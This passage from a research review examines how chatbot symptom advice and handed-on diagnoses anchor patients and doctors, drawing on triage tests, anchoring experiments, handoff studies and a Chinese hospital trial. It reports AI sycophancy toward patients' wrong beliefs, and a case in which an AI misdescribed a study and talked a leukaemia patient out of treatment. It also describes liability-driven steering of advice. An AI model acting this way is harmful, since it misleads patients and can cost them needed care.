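Both teams deliberately gave the patients wrong beliefs. Real patients are often right, and an assistant does no harm by agreeing with them when they are. The 12-point loss therefore applies only to wrong guesses and doesn't measure how many users leave a conversation misled.

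These results are partial evidence that assistants do more than repeat what users already think. In more than four out of five close-alternative conversations, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna ended with a leading diagnosis other than the patient's. Current assistants can therefore introduce a new explanation into the patient's account, which supporters of the observations-first view fear and supporters of the full-answer view hope for. Withholding the assistant's conclusion would avoid confirming some wrong guesses, but it would also remove many corrections.

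### When a relative plays the symptoms down

A user's description can also contain someone else's opinion. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested this on OpenAI's ChatGPT Health in January 2026. They wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without measurements such as blood results. Each version had 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, and whether a relative or friend had played the symptoms down. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately. Three doctors had already agreed on the right levels.

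Half the scenarios were borderline, and for these the doctors accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The relative's remark raised the share of shifted answers in these scenarios from 3.3% (8 of 240) to 13.3% (32 of 240). Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation*, a summary for clinicians, adds that the answers shifted towards less urgent care. One of the borderline scenarios was a swollen calf after long-haul travel, which suggests the kind of clot that may have reached the breathless man's lung.

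The remark shifted advice in borderline cases, but most of the shifted advice was still acceptable. Only about 3 of the 480 borderline answers were less urgent than the doctors would allow. In clear-cut urgent and emergency cases, the remark had no significant effect, with 13.4% of answers not urgent enough when it was included and 17.9% when it was not.

The test is better known for finding that ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than was needed in 52% of emergencies. This figure comes from 64 answers about two conditions: a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes). ChatGPT Health made no such mistake in another 128 answers about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta.

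David Fraile-Navarro, the Australian doctor who contrasted AI assistants with search engines, has disputed the 52% figure. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave six other models one variant of each scenario. With the original wording and answer format, the models under-rated 17% of the emergencies. The figure rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in patients' language and let the models answer in prose, but it was 21% when the models answered the same rewritten cases with a single letter. In all the prose answers scored as under-rating the emergency, the models had advised the patient to be seen the same day, which the scoring counted as "within 24–48 hours".

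The same researchers tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 on all 16 original variants of each emergency, without measurements. GPT-5.2 recommended the emergency department every time. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it in only 7 of 16 asthma variants and 9 of 16 ketoacidosis variants, and its answers varied most when the relative's remark was present. Such a remark may therefore sway some models even in an emergency, although 16 answers per condition is a very small sample.

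Ramaswamy and colleagues also told ChatGPT Health to answer without asking questions. In an ordinary chat, an assistant could ask what the relative had seen. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues let models answer freely, 37% of the replies included at least one question for the patient, and 60% contained advice that depended on information the model didn't have, such as whether the patient's glucose was above a certain level. Such advice is reasonable, but the patient has to remember both the recommendation and when it applies.

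### What people take from the answer

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well people manage this. They asked 1,298 British adults to imagine themselves in medical scenarios, such as being a student with a sudden, severe headache. Some participants could consult one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly web searches or their own knowledge. Everyone then chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered.

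When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which means a little under half of them named one.

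Some of the loss happened when users described the case to the model. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73% of the chats, well below their rate when given the full scenario. Of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those the user supplied more later. Several users mainly asked closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited how the models could reply. The breathless man's question about his heart failure is also a closed question.

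Small differences in wording could also change the model's advice substantially. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Users also left out relevant conditions when they reported their conclusions. About two-thirds of the chats contained a relevant condition, but only about a third of the final lists did. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of the suggestions were right. Users then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were right, so their lists were about 40% shorter but not much more accurate. A doctor who heard these lists would have fewer possibilities to consider, and the right one would often be missing.

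This is a problem for the full-answer view, because an answer that mentions a clot in the lung cannot help the doctor if the patient forgets or discards that information. A written note might preserve it, which supports the structured-handover view. But the participants typed their lists straight after the chat, and nobody has shown that an anxious patient describing a real illness days later would forget or discard the same information.

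When deciding what to believe, two users seem to have treated the model as a person, and one explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Fluent explanations may encourage this. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about models that display their reasoning. Another user was more careful and held back some information to test the model's suggestions.

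The experiment ran from August to October 2024, and its models are long out of date. Newer ones would probably ask better questions. The participants also had no illness and no prior theory to defend, so the experiment measured how information gets lost, not how beliefs become harder to change.

However, Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with language models in place of the human participants, and the results cast some doubt on the simulations. The simulated users named a relevant condition far more often than people did (60.7% of the time) and did well on different scenarios. The experiments with insistent simulated patients are therefore good evidence of how a model reacts to pressure, but not of how much pressure real patients apply or what they conclude afterwards.

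### A reworded story

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ding and Wang interviewed 48 Chinese adults, most of them 25 or younger, who had used AI to interpret symptoms, and surveyed another 546 in January 2026. The interviewees said AI had taught them medical terms, helped them organize their symptoms and given them questions to ask. Some who tended to worry felt calmer afterwards, and some who usually avoided doctors decided to see one.

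Many patients also hid their use of AI. They presented its ideas as their own reflections or as tentative questions, and one explained that the doctor might otherwise think "I didn't trust him". This supports Adelaide lecturer Emily Kirkpatrick's impression that patients rarely volunteer that they have used AI, although Ding and Wang did not count how many hid it. Patients who told their doctors generally got fuller explanations. When patients hide the source, the doctor can more easily count the same facts twice.

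Patients can make the same mistake. Ding and Wang found that interviewees often took agreement between the AI and the doctor as independent confirmation. But if a patient has told the doctor the AI's explanation as their own idea, the doctor may agree partly because of what the patient said. The patient then leaves more confident in the diagnosis than the evidence supports and has no reason to question it later.

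In the survey, people who rated the AI's explanations more highly also trusted their doctors more. On five-point scales, each extra point of perceived AI quality was associated with 0.69 points more reported agreement between the AI and the doctor, and 0.65 points more understanding of the doctor's reasoning. Both were associated with slightly higher trust in the doctor. Ding and Wang conclude that AI may support medical authority rather than undermine it.

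The survey is weak evidence that AI causes the trust. Respondents answered all the questions at one time, and the analysis did not adjust for differences between them, so people who tend to give generous ratings could produce the same pattern. The AI conversation and the doctor's visit did not have to concern the same illness. The survey measured "calibrated appraisal", a proportionate sense of how serious the symptoms are, by asking respondents to rate their own judgement. A man who felt calmer because an assistant had attributed his symptoms to his familiar heart trouble could have scored well on this measure.

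Learning medical terms could change a patient's account in two ways. The man might say he has "orthopnoea" when he means he slept badly and propped himself up on a pillow. The word means breathlessness when lying flat, a typical sign of heart failure, and the doctor might treat it as a clinical finding. He might also search his memory for symptoms that fit. If the assistant asks whether his ankles swell, he may decide that they do, a little. But a similar question could prompt him to mention his aching calf, which is real and would otherwise have gone unmentioned. A doctor who has only the final account can't easily tell whether the assistant helped the man remember a symptom or led him to imagine it.

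No study seems to have measured either change directly. The interviewees reported learning terms, but nobody recorded how they described their symptoms before and after the chat. In the study by Zuo and colleagues, simulated patients emphasized symptoms that fitted their theory because the researchers had told them to, so the study is not evidence that real patients do this.

The remaining evidence is individual accounts. The physician Kumara Raja Sundar gave one in a 2025 essay in the medical journal JAMA. Ding and Wang's interviews contain several others, with differing outcomes. One person with lasting stomach pain suspected a virus that was in the news, but both the AI and the doctor attributed the pain to recent meals. Another person's dentist wanted to extract a painful tooth, but the patient had learned from an AI that rinsing out the infected area might help. The patient asked to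 try that first, and the dentist agreed. In a third case, the AI had suggested shingles as a cause of radiating pain, while the first doctor saw no rash and recommended a breast examination. A second doctor later confirmed that shingles could cause such pain, and the patient lost some trust in the first.

The worst outcome among these accounts is the death of Joe Riley, an elderly man with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia. Manoranjan and colleagues retell his case from The New York Times. An AI persuaded him, wrongly, that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse. His son consulted two doctors who had written a study that the AI relied on and misdescribed, and both contradicted the AI. Riley still refused treatment until it was too late. The AI had not influenced his doctors' judgment, but they could not help him while he believed it.

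Warning users may not prevent this. Manoranjan and colleagues cite an experiment in which warning labels changed how people saw a sycophantic AI but not how much it influenced them. They conclude that developers have to change how the models behave rather than rely on users' awareness of the problem.

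## Whether experts follow a diagnosis they are handed

The two doctors who rejected Joe Riley's theory had written the study behind it. Most doctors know much less about where a patient's explanation came from. Researchers have tested how well doctors judge a diagnosis they are handed by giving them one, sometimes wrong, along with the case. The diagnoses in these experiments came from family doctors, colleagues or the researchers' own case booklets, never from a chatbot, and a doctor may well give a family doctor's opinion more weight than a chatbot's.

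### A family doctor's opinion by telephone

The experiment closest to a patient repeating a chatbot's opinion took place in Basel. In *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021) asked participants to play the doctor on call in an emergency department. A mannequin with a pulse and a moving chest played the patient, a 49-year-old accountant having a heart attack. An experienced physician spoke for the patient through a loudspeaker in the mannequin's head.

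When participants asked the patient why he had come, he said he had phoned his family doctor about sudden chest pain and shortness of breath, and the doctor had sent him to hospital urgently. He also said the doctor had called it a medical emergency, a heart attack or a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung), with the version chosen at random. After that, every patient followed the same script and answered only what the participant asked. The family doctor had not examined him and so had based the diagnosis on the patient's own description, as a chatbot would.

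Participants had four minutes with the patient. Those who heard the wrong diagnosis got a fifth minute, to allow for the time it takes to check it. A senior physician then called the participants away and asked what they thought the patient had. The researchers marked an answer correct if it mentioned a heart attack, even as one possibility.

Of the 52 fourth-year medical students who heard no diagnosis, 48 (92%) got it right. Of the 52 who heard "pulmonary embolism", only 14 (27%) did, and 31 gave pulmonary embolism as their own conclusion. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 44 physicians training in internal medicine or intensive care, who had typically graduated eight to ten years earlier. Without a diagnosis, 20 of 21 (95%) were right. With the wrong one, 15 of 23 (65%) were right and 6 (26%) repeated the family doctor's mistake. (The paper's abstract gives 19% for this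 last figure, which is a slip.)

Physicians therefore resisted the wrong diagnosis much better than students, but about a third of them still missed a heart attack that almost all their colleagues recognized. It is uncertain how much accuracy the physicians lost. Meyer and colleagues planned to include about 80 physicians but stopped at a scheduled halfway check because the difference was already large enough, and trials that stop early for this reason tend to overstate effects. The groups were also small, so the true loss could be anywhere from roughly 10 to 50 percentage points.

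The experiment also had little room to show a benefit, because students who didn't hear the correct diagnosis were still right 92% of the time. Those who heard it were right 94% of the time. Harder cases would better test whether a good early suggestion helps.

The patient had textbook symptoms of a heart attack, with a pressing, constricting pain that spread to his left elbow and neck. Little about him suggested a clot, since he had no cough, swollen leg, pain on breathing or recent travel. But participants learned this only if they asked. Video recordings show that students who had heard the wrong diagnosis asked a median of seven questions, the same as students who had heard none, although they had a minute longer. Among students who had heard the wrong diagnosis, those who asked what the pain felt like and where it spread were more likely to reach the right answer. No other question independently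 predicted success.

At the start of the workshop, the students wrote down the typical symptoms of a heart attack. Those who listed the character and spread of the pain were no more likely than the rest to ask the patient about them, so ignorance does not explain why some students failed to ask.

Participants also did little to check for the clot. The students who had heard of it typically asked one question about its specific symptoms or risk factors, and the physicians asked three. Meyer and colleagues suggest that vague symptoms such as chest pain and breathlessness, which fit both conditions, may have seemed to confirm whatever diagnosis came first. Students who had heard the correct diagnosis from the family doctor settled on it just as prematurely, asking even fewer questions overall, a median of five.

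Participants chose tests and treatments that fit the diagnosis they had in mind. About half of the physicians who had heard "pulmonary embolism" ordered a D-dimer, a blood test for clots, compared with 3 of 18 in the other group. They also examined the patient's legs more often, and only 4 of 19 gave nitroglycerin, a drug for heart-related chest pain, compared with 16 of 21 physicians who had heard no diagnosis.

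An electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, would probably have revealed the heart attack whatever the participant believed. Six of the eight physicians who reached a wrong conclusion had ordered one, so 21 of the 23 physicians either made the right diagnosis or asked for the test most likely to correct them. Only 28 of the 52 students who had heard the wrong diagnosis did either, compared with 51 of the 52 who had heard no diagnosis.

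The wrong diagnosis probably distorted the physicians' opinions more than it would have harmed the patient, because doctors order an electrocardiogram for chest pain almost routinely. A breathless man with heart failure lacks this protection, because doctors don't check for a clot in the lungs as routinely.

### Letters, booklets and slides

A similar experiment in Rotterdam found no loss of accuracy. In *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning*, Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022) gave medical interns, who were students aged about 24 on hospital rotations, six invented cases written as referral letters from a family doctor. For each intern, two letters named only the main complaint, two suggested the correct diagnosis and two suggested a plausible wrong one. The analysis covered 39 interns.

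The interns' average score, out of a possible 1, was 0.46 without a suggested diagnosis, 0.57 with a correct one and 0.51 with a wrong one. These differences were small enough to be chance. But when the interns later reviewed the cases and listed alternative diagnoses, they listed fewer for letters that had suggested a diagnosis, whether or not it was right. They averaged 1.85 alternatives for letters without a suggestion, 1.52 for letters with a correct one and 1.42 for letters with a wrong one.

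Staal and colleagues point out that a shorter list of possible diagnoses could be worse or simply more efficient. The length of the list matters most when the illness takes an unexpected turn, because a doctor can more easily return to a possibility already on the list. An experiment that ends with a single written answer cannot detect this effect.

The Dutch experiment's small sample only partly explains why the two experiments disagree. Judging from the spread of the scores, it could have missed an average loss of about 10 points, but it would probably have detected a loss of 30 and almost certainly the 65 points that the Swiss students lost. The sample is a bigger problem for individual cases, which had only 11 to 16 answers per version. In a case of breathlessness caused by heart failure, all 12 interns were right without a suggestion, 10 of 11 were right when the letter suggested pneumonia,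 and only 11 of 16 were right when it suggested heart failure. A correct suggestion seems unlikely to do more harm than a wrong one, so the difference is probably due to chance.

The difficulty of the cases explains more. A wrong suggestion can lower the success rate only by misleading people who would otherwise have been right, and the interns got fewer than half the cases right on their own. In the first case, a twisted ovary, only 2 of 12 were right without help. Suggesting appendicitis barely changed the success rate, at 2 of 15, while suggesting a twisted ovary raised it to 6 of 12.

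Staal and colleagues propose another explanation, that inexperienced interns reason slowly and analytically, so they notice details that contradict the suggestion. This fits badly with the Basel results, where the students were much easier to mislead than the physicians.

The task also differed. The letters contained all the clinical information, and a wrong suggestion could not remove any of it. The interns worked on their own phones or laptops with no fixed time limit and took about two minutes per case. The participants in Basel had to ask for the information while examining and treating a frightened patient under time pressure, so a wrong diagnosis could keep them from learning that the pain spread to the left arm.

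However, doctors in a hurry can still accept a wrong diagnosis when they have all the information. In *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them* (2012), van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues gave 38 Dutch doctors training in internal medicine eight written cases, with 75 seconds for each. Each case began with a suggested diagnosis, and the doctors had to agree or disagree with it. They accepted 80% of the correct suggestions and, judging by their mean scores, about 41% of the wrong ones, although the paper's discussion gives 52%. In a pilot study, 15 similar participants diagnosed the same cases in the same time without suggestions. They were right in 82% of the cases that later included a wrong suggestion.

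| Experiment | Format and time | Right without a suggestion | Right with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues, students | Simulated patient, 4 to 5 minutes | 92% | 27% |
| Meyer and colleagues, physicians | Simulated patient, 4 to 5 minutes | 95% | 65% |
| van den Berge and colleagues, doctors in training | Written case, 75 seconds | 82% (pilot group) | 59% (rejected the suggestion) |
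| Staal and colleagues, interns | Referral letter, about 2 minutes | 46% | 51% |

The figures for van den Berge and colleagues compare slightly different tasks, because a doctor could reject a suggested diagnosis without knowing the right one. That should have made judging a suggestion easier than diagnosing alone, but the doctors still did worse at it. Across the experiments in the table, wrong suggestions did harm when people had little time and would mostly have been right on their own. The experiments differ in too many other ways to separate the effects of these two conditions.

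Van den Berge and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether doctors adjust their trust to the source. Half the doctors saw the four correct suggestions first, and half saw the four wrong ones first. The order did not affect how sceptical or trusting they were of the next four. The researchers concede that four cases may be too few to build up trust or distrust. But if the result holds more widely, doctors may be slow to learn from experience how much to trust a particular chatbot's diagnoses.

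Experienced specialists who can see all the evidence are also open to influence. *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022) reports a trial with 149 dermatopathologists, who diagnose skin disease by examining tissue under a microscope. Each read 18 slides, ranging from harmless moles to invasive melanoma, and read them again at least a year later. According to the University of Washington, the researchers didn't tell them the slides were the same. For a random selection of slides in the second round, participants also saw another dermatopathologist's real diagnosis, which the researchers always chose to be more or less severe than the participant's own first reading.

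People sometimes change their minds about difficult slides even without seeing an earlier diagnosis, so the trial compared these changes with changes on slides that came without one. Participants were 1.52 times as likely to switch to a more severe diagnosis if they had seen a colleague's more severe one, and 1.38 times as likely to switch to a less severe diagnosis if they had seen a less severe one. A colleague's diagnosis is evidence, and some of these changes must have been improvements, but in other cases participants abandoned a correct diagnosis for a wrong one.

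They were mostly unaware of this. Healio (2022) reports that 85% had said beforehand that they preferred to see the earlier diagnosis, and that none had said it greatly influenced them. Those who had claimed to be "not at all influenced" shifted about as much as the rest. This counts against the expert's-responsibility view, because experts who don't notice an influence are unlikely to correct for it by trying harder. Joann Elmore, one of the researchers, told Healio that second readers should perhaps work without seeing the first opinion. A laboratory can easily arrange that for a slide, but a hospital can't easily keep a doctor from hearing what a patient thinks he has.

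### Heart failure at the triage desk

These experiments used mannequins, letters and slides. Ly and colleagues looked for the same effect in real emergency departments, using records of 108,019 visits to 104 American veterans' hospitals and clinics from 2011 to 2018. All the patients had heart failure and had come in short of breath, and none had recently filled a prescription for an anti-clotting drug. Their average age was 72, and nearly all were men. Ly and colleagues advise giving physicians symptoms rather than diagnoses, which supports the observations-first view.

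The triage nurse's note of the reason for the visit usually mentioned only breathlessness, but in 4.1% of visits it also mentioned heart failure, for example as "SOB/CHF" (shortness of breath/congestive heart failure). The researchers compared these visits with the rest, adjusting for differences between the patients.

Doctors were about a third less likely to test patients for a lung clot when the note mentioned heart failure (8.8% of patients, compared with 13.4% when it did not). When they did test, the first test came 15.5 minutes later, at 90 minutes after arrival. A blood test for worsening heart failure was more common, at 78% compared with 71%. Physicians in Basel also chose tests that fitted the diagnosis they had heard.

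But nobody assigned the notes at random. Patients whose notes mentioned heart failure had lived with it for longer and had been in hospital for it more often in the past year. They were less likely to have had recent cancer or an earlier clot, and fewer of them had a fast heartbeat or low oxygen. A sensible doctor would test such patients for a clot somewhat less often even without reading the note. Ly and colleagues adjusted for all these factors and compared visits to the same physician, so differences in how readily doctors order tests do not explain the gap. A smaller sample of closely matched patients gave similar but less precise results.

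However, records leave out much of what a nurse sees. A nurse may notice swelling in both legs, which suggests heart failure, or recognize a man who comes in every few months with fluid in his lungs. If nurses mentioned heart failure when they noticed such things, and doctors noticed them too, patients whose notes mentioned it would be tested less even if the note itself had no effect.

Ly and colleagues answer this by checking how many patients were diagnosed with a lung clot within 30 days. The figure was 1.2% for patients whose notes mentioned heart failure and 1.1% for the others. If nurses had been picking out patients with a lower risk of clots, the first figure should have been lower. Given the statistical uncertainty, the first group's risk could still have been about a fifth lower, but doctors tested that group about a third less often, so the nurses' hidden knowledge probably doesn't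 explain the whole gap in testing.

This argument has two weaknesses. Doctors find clots by testing for them, so a group they test less may have more undetected clots, which would make the reduced testing look even less justified. On the other hand, some clots that doctors found weeks later may have formed after the visit and could hide a real difference in risk on the day of the visit.

The evidence that the note delayed diagnosis is weaker than the evidence that it reduced testing. After adjustment, doctors found a clot during the emergency visit in 0.08% of patients whose notes mentioned heart failure and 0.23% of the others. The first group had only about 4,400 visits, and its unadjusted rate of 0.05% amounts to about two patients, compared with ten or eleven at the other group's rate. Even when the notes didn't mention heart failure, doctors found only about a fifth of the clots that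 were eventually diagnosed during the emergency visit itself. Ly and colleagues think anchoring probably contributes little to delayed diagnosis compared with other causes, and they don't know whether the delays harmed anyone.

They also acknowledge that the patient may have influenced the doctor directly. A man who tells the nurse "it's my heart failure again" will probably tell the doctor the same. In that case, changing what nurses write would achieve little, but the study would be even more relevant to AI assistants, because the patient's own framing would have changed what the doctor looked for. The study supports the observations-first view if the mention of heart failure influenced the doctor, whether it came from the note or the patient, but not if unrecorded signs of heart failure explain the gap.

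The likely effect on any one patient is modest. Among 1,000 patients like the man in the example, doctors would order about 46 fewer tests for a clot if the note mentioned heart failure, and about 11 of the 1,000 would turn out to have a clot. Doctors would leave most of the 1,000 untested with or without that mention. For this man, mentioning the flight might matter more than leaving heart failure out of the note, but the study has no data on what patients said about travel.

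### From the emergency department to the ward

Claims about diagnostic momentum often concern the handoff from the emergency department to a ward team, which receives a diagnosis along with the patient. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) explains how this handoff could go wrong. An emergency doctor admitting someone with severe abdominal pain may be certain only that the patient has no immediately life-threatening condition, such as a ruptured aorta. If the ward doctor takes this certainty to mean that the diagnosis is final, the search for a cause may end.

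This mechanism is plausible, but AHRQ's account doesn't measure it, and neither do many of the examples in the literature. *Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition* (Kshatri, 2026), a review of such handoffs, lists labels that could hide a more serious condition, including "anxiety" for a lung clot and "gastritis" for a heart attack. Kshatri composed these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how often such mistakes happen.

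The case report *Cognitive Errors and Risks Associated with Provider Handoffs* (Frye, Adewale and colleagues, 2018) describes a 23-year-old woman who came to an emergency department with six headaches in two and a half weeks. She had no history of migraine, but doctors diagnosed it and treated her for it repeatedly. At a change of shift, one doctor handed her over as "a migraine, medicated, discharge pending improvement". The next doctor found her drowsy and at first attributed this to the medicines. When she was still drowsy hours later and began answering questions wrongly, a scan showed that a sinus infection had eroded through bone towards her brain. She survived, but had a stroke a week later.

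The migraine label probably delayed the correct diagnosis. However, earlier scans of her head had found nothing, so doctors had some reason to believe it was a migraine, and no one can know how they would have acted without the label. The doctor who took over at the change of shift was handed the wrong diagnosis, but reconsidered it and ordered the decisive scan.

Better measurements come from hospitals in Michigan, where researchers checked diagnoses of pneumonia and urinary infection against national criteria. Gupta, Petty and colleagues studied patients at 46 hospitals in *Overdiagnosis of urinary tract infection linked to overdiagnosis of pneumonia*. Some patients had received antibiotics from an emergency clinician for an infection that didn't meet the criteria. On their third day in hospital, 90% of those diagnosed with pneumonia (796 of 885) and 82% of those diagnosed with a urinary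 infection (952 of 1,164) were still taking antibiotics. Malani, Gupta and colleagues extended the work to 68 hospitals in *Diagnostic Momentum in Hospitalized Patients With Pneumonia and UTI* and found almost the same figures. The two studies share several researchers and probably many hospitals, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

Such treatment can harm patients. CIDRAP's *Inappropriate diagnosis of pneumonia in adult patients common, study finds*, a news report on another study of Michigan hospitals, says that nearly 88% of patients with an unjustified pneumonia diagnosis received a full course of antibiotics, and that those who did had more side effects. At a British hospital, *Diagnostic uncertainty and urinary tract infection in the emergency department* found no clear evidence of infection in more than 60% of patients treated for one, but doctors stopped the antibiotics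 within 72 hours in fewer than a quarter. Some of these patients may still have had an infection, because about 20% of people with a lower urinary infection have a negative urine culture.

These studies show that treatment usually continues after an unjustified diagnosis, but not how much the inherited diagnosis contributes to this. They have no comparison group of ward doctors who saw the same patients without being given a diagnosis, and those doctors might have made the same mistake. A doctor may also doubt the diagnosis but continue the antibiotics as a precaution.

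A small study from Texas shows why continued treatment is an unreliable sign of continued belief. In *NO-CAP*, LaDow, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed 89 patients whom emergency doctors had wrongly diagnosed with pneumonia. They excluded patients with another infection that needed antibiotics. The diagnosis was still in place at discharge for 73 patients, and ward doctors had dropped it for the other 16. Yet the patients whose diagnosis was dropped received antibiotics for a median of eight days, compared with seven for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because the study recorded the diagnosis as well as the drugs, it is better evidence that the label itself lasts, though it covers only one hospital and has no comparison group.

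Differences between hospitals suggest that whether a label persists depends partly on the workplace. In the 68 hospitals that Malani and colleagues studied, the share of wrongly diagnosed pneumonia patients who got at least three days of antibiotics ranged from 54% to 100%. The share was higher in smaller, rural and non-academic hospitals. This gives some support to the expert's-responsibility view, since hospitals with more resources did better. But existing programmes to reduce unnecessary antibiotics appeared to make little difference, and the researchers could not say what would.

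Ward teams revise some of the diagnoses they are handed. Ackfeld, Guechi and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis*, followed 515 patients at a Swiss hospital and found that the emergency diagnosis was wrong or incomplete in 10.1%, judged by the ward's diagnosis at discharge. The study would miss any mistake that the ward adopted, because the two diagnoses would agree. The odds of a later change were 70% lower when an outside specialist had seen the patient in the emergency department. Specialists may have been right more often or seen easier cases, but Ackfeld and colleagues also suggest that ward doctors may be less willing to challenge an expert's opinion. If so, ward doctors might be more likely to revise a diagnosis they knew came from a chatbot than one they knew came from a cardiologist.

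A handoff can also be used to look for mistakes. *Leveraging Care Transitions to Identify Diagnostic Errors in Hospital Medicine* describes a study in which hospital doctors who took over a colleague's patients reported whether any diagnosis had changed. Reviewers then judged whether each change reflected an earlier error, and found errors in 5.8% of 1,011 patients, including some whose first doctor had never considered the right diagnosis. Most doctors at a change of shift aren't asked to report changes, and being asked may have encouraged these doctors to reconsider the diagnosis.

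No study seems to have followed a diagnosis through several handoffs and recorded how sure each recipient was. The hospital studies measure only whether a diagnosis or treatment survives one transfer. Researchers could test this directly by passing a case with a diagnosis along a chain of doctors, each of whom would estimate the probability of the diagnosis and write the summary for the next. A second chain would start with the same symptoms but no diagnosis. If momentum works as Croskerry describes, certainty would rise faster in the first chain, even though neither chain received new evidence.

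The closest measurement comes from the interns in Rotterdam, and it covers only one step. They rated their confidence at 6.2 out of 10 when the letter contained no suggested diagnosis, 6.2 when the suggested diagnosis was right and 6.4 when it was wrong. A suggestion reduced the number of alternatives they listed but did not make them noticeably more confident.

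## What happened when hospital patients were given a chatbot before their visit

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first large field experiment on what doctors do when their patients have had the chance to consult a chatbot. The researchers, all economists, worked with a large public hospital in Sichuan, in south-western China, for a month in the summer of 2025.

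Patients there book directly with a specialist, without a family doctor to explain their symptoms first, and a visit lasts about nine minutes. The average patient was 45, and 44% were farmers. The researchers expected few of them to be using AI already. This made the chatbot's effect easier to isolate, because patients who weren't given it were unlikely to have consulted another one. But people who have used ChatGPT for years might respond differently.

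### Two rounds of random assignment

Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 179 doctors to an exposed group of 117 and an unexposed group of 62. Whenever a patient booked online with an exposed doctor, a second random draw determined whether the patient received a link to the chatbot. Patients of unexposed doctors never received one. The final sample contained 11,666 completed visits to exposed doctors (5,828 with the link and 5,838 without) and 6,010 visits to unexposed doctors.

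Comparing patients of the same doctor shows the effect of offering the chatbot, because differences in doctors' habits cancel out. But a doctor who sees many chatbot users might start to treat all patients differently, including those who weren't offered the chatbot, and the comparison would then miss part of the effect. Researchers can check for this by looking at the doctors whose patients weren't offered the chatbot.

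Patients received the link as soon as they booked, typically a day before the visit, and the hospital sent a separate message encouraging them to use it. The chatbot asked patients to describe their symptoms and gave them explanations and general advice, with a notice that a doctor should make the decisions. Patients used it before 998 visits, 17% of those for which they had the link. Younger people, men, people with formal jobs and first-time visitors were more likely to try it.

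### Warnings about drugs, recommendations for tests

The researchers analysed the conversations from 956 visits, which contained 1,192 patient messages and the replies. More than four-fifths of the conversations had one message and one reply. Two-thirds of the messages described symptoms and asked what was causing them. Only 12% mainly asked about treatment, and 5% about whether to have a particular test.

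The chatbot brought up drugs and tests far more often than patients did, and it handled drugs very differently from tests. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether each reply recommended a treatment or test and whether it included a caution.

| Topic | Patient messages that mention it | Replies that mention it | Mentions that recommend it without caution | Mentions that include a caution |
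|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests | 8.5% | 58.2% | 94.5% | 3.3% |
| General medication | 11.4% | 58.9% | 19.1% | 69.7% |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 0.8% | 11.0% | 3.8% | 90.8% |
| Antibiotics | 0.1% | 18.2% | 7.8% | 87.6% |

Chen and colleagues call such advice directional and attribute the direction to guardrails, the restrictions developers build into a model to keep it from giving risky answers. A developer could be sued if its model recommends a drug that harms someone, but the patient and the health system bear the cost of an unnecessary test. The researchers note that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models at the time listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as one of their objectives.

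Other models showed the same pattern. The researchers sent 957 of the patients' opening messages to six of them: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and two Chinese models, Qwen3.5-plus and DeepSeek-V3. They did this twice, describing the model once as a pre-visit assistant and once as a medical consultant. When the models mentioned tests, all six recommended them without caution 92 to 99% of the time. For medication, the figure ranged from 10% to 56%, and the hospital's chatbot was closest to GPT-5.5.

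Chen and colleagues argue that this wide range reflects developers' choices, because neutral summaries of the medical evidence would not differ so much between models. That is plausible, but models also differ in training data and medical skill. The top of the range is also partly due to the scoring. GPT-4o often wrote that "the doctor may prescribe" a drug, which counted as a recommendation without caution. Listing tests and their purposes also counted as a recommendation, which helped raise the figures for tests. A careful doctor answering a stranger by text might well warn against taking leftover antibiotics and suggest a blood test without thinking about lawsuits, so the direction of the advice is better established than the motive behind it.

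This complicates the observations-first view. When an assistant declines to prescribe and refers people to a doctor for tests, they can still arrive wary of pills and expecting a scan. That is a kind of steering they did not ask for, even though the assistant may seem to be leaving the decision to the expert.

### What the doctors did

Offering the chatbot changed treatment in the same direction as the advice. The table gives the average across all visits to exposed doctors, the effect of offering access, and the estimated effect on patients who used the chatbot. The effects are in percentage points.

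| Outcome of the visit | Average | Effect of offering access | Estimated effect of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | 87% | −4.6 | −27 |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 18% | −2.2 | −13 |
| Antibiotics | 13% | −1.5 | −9 |
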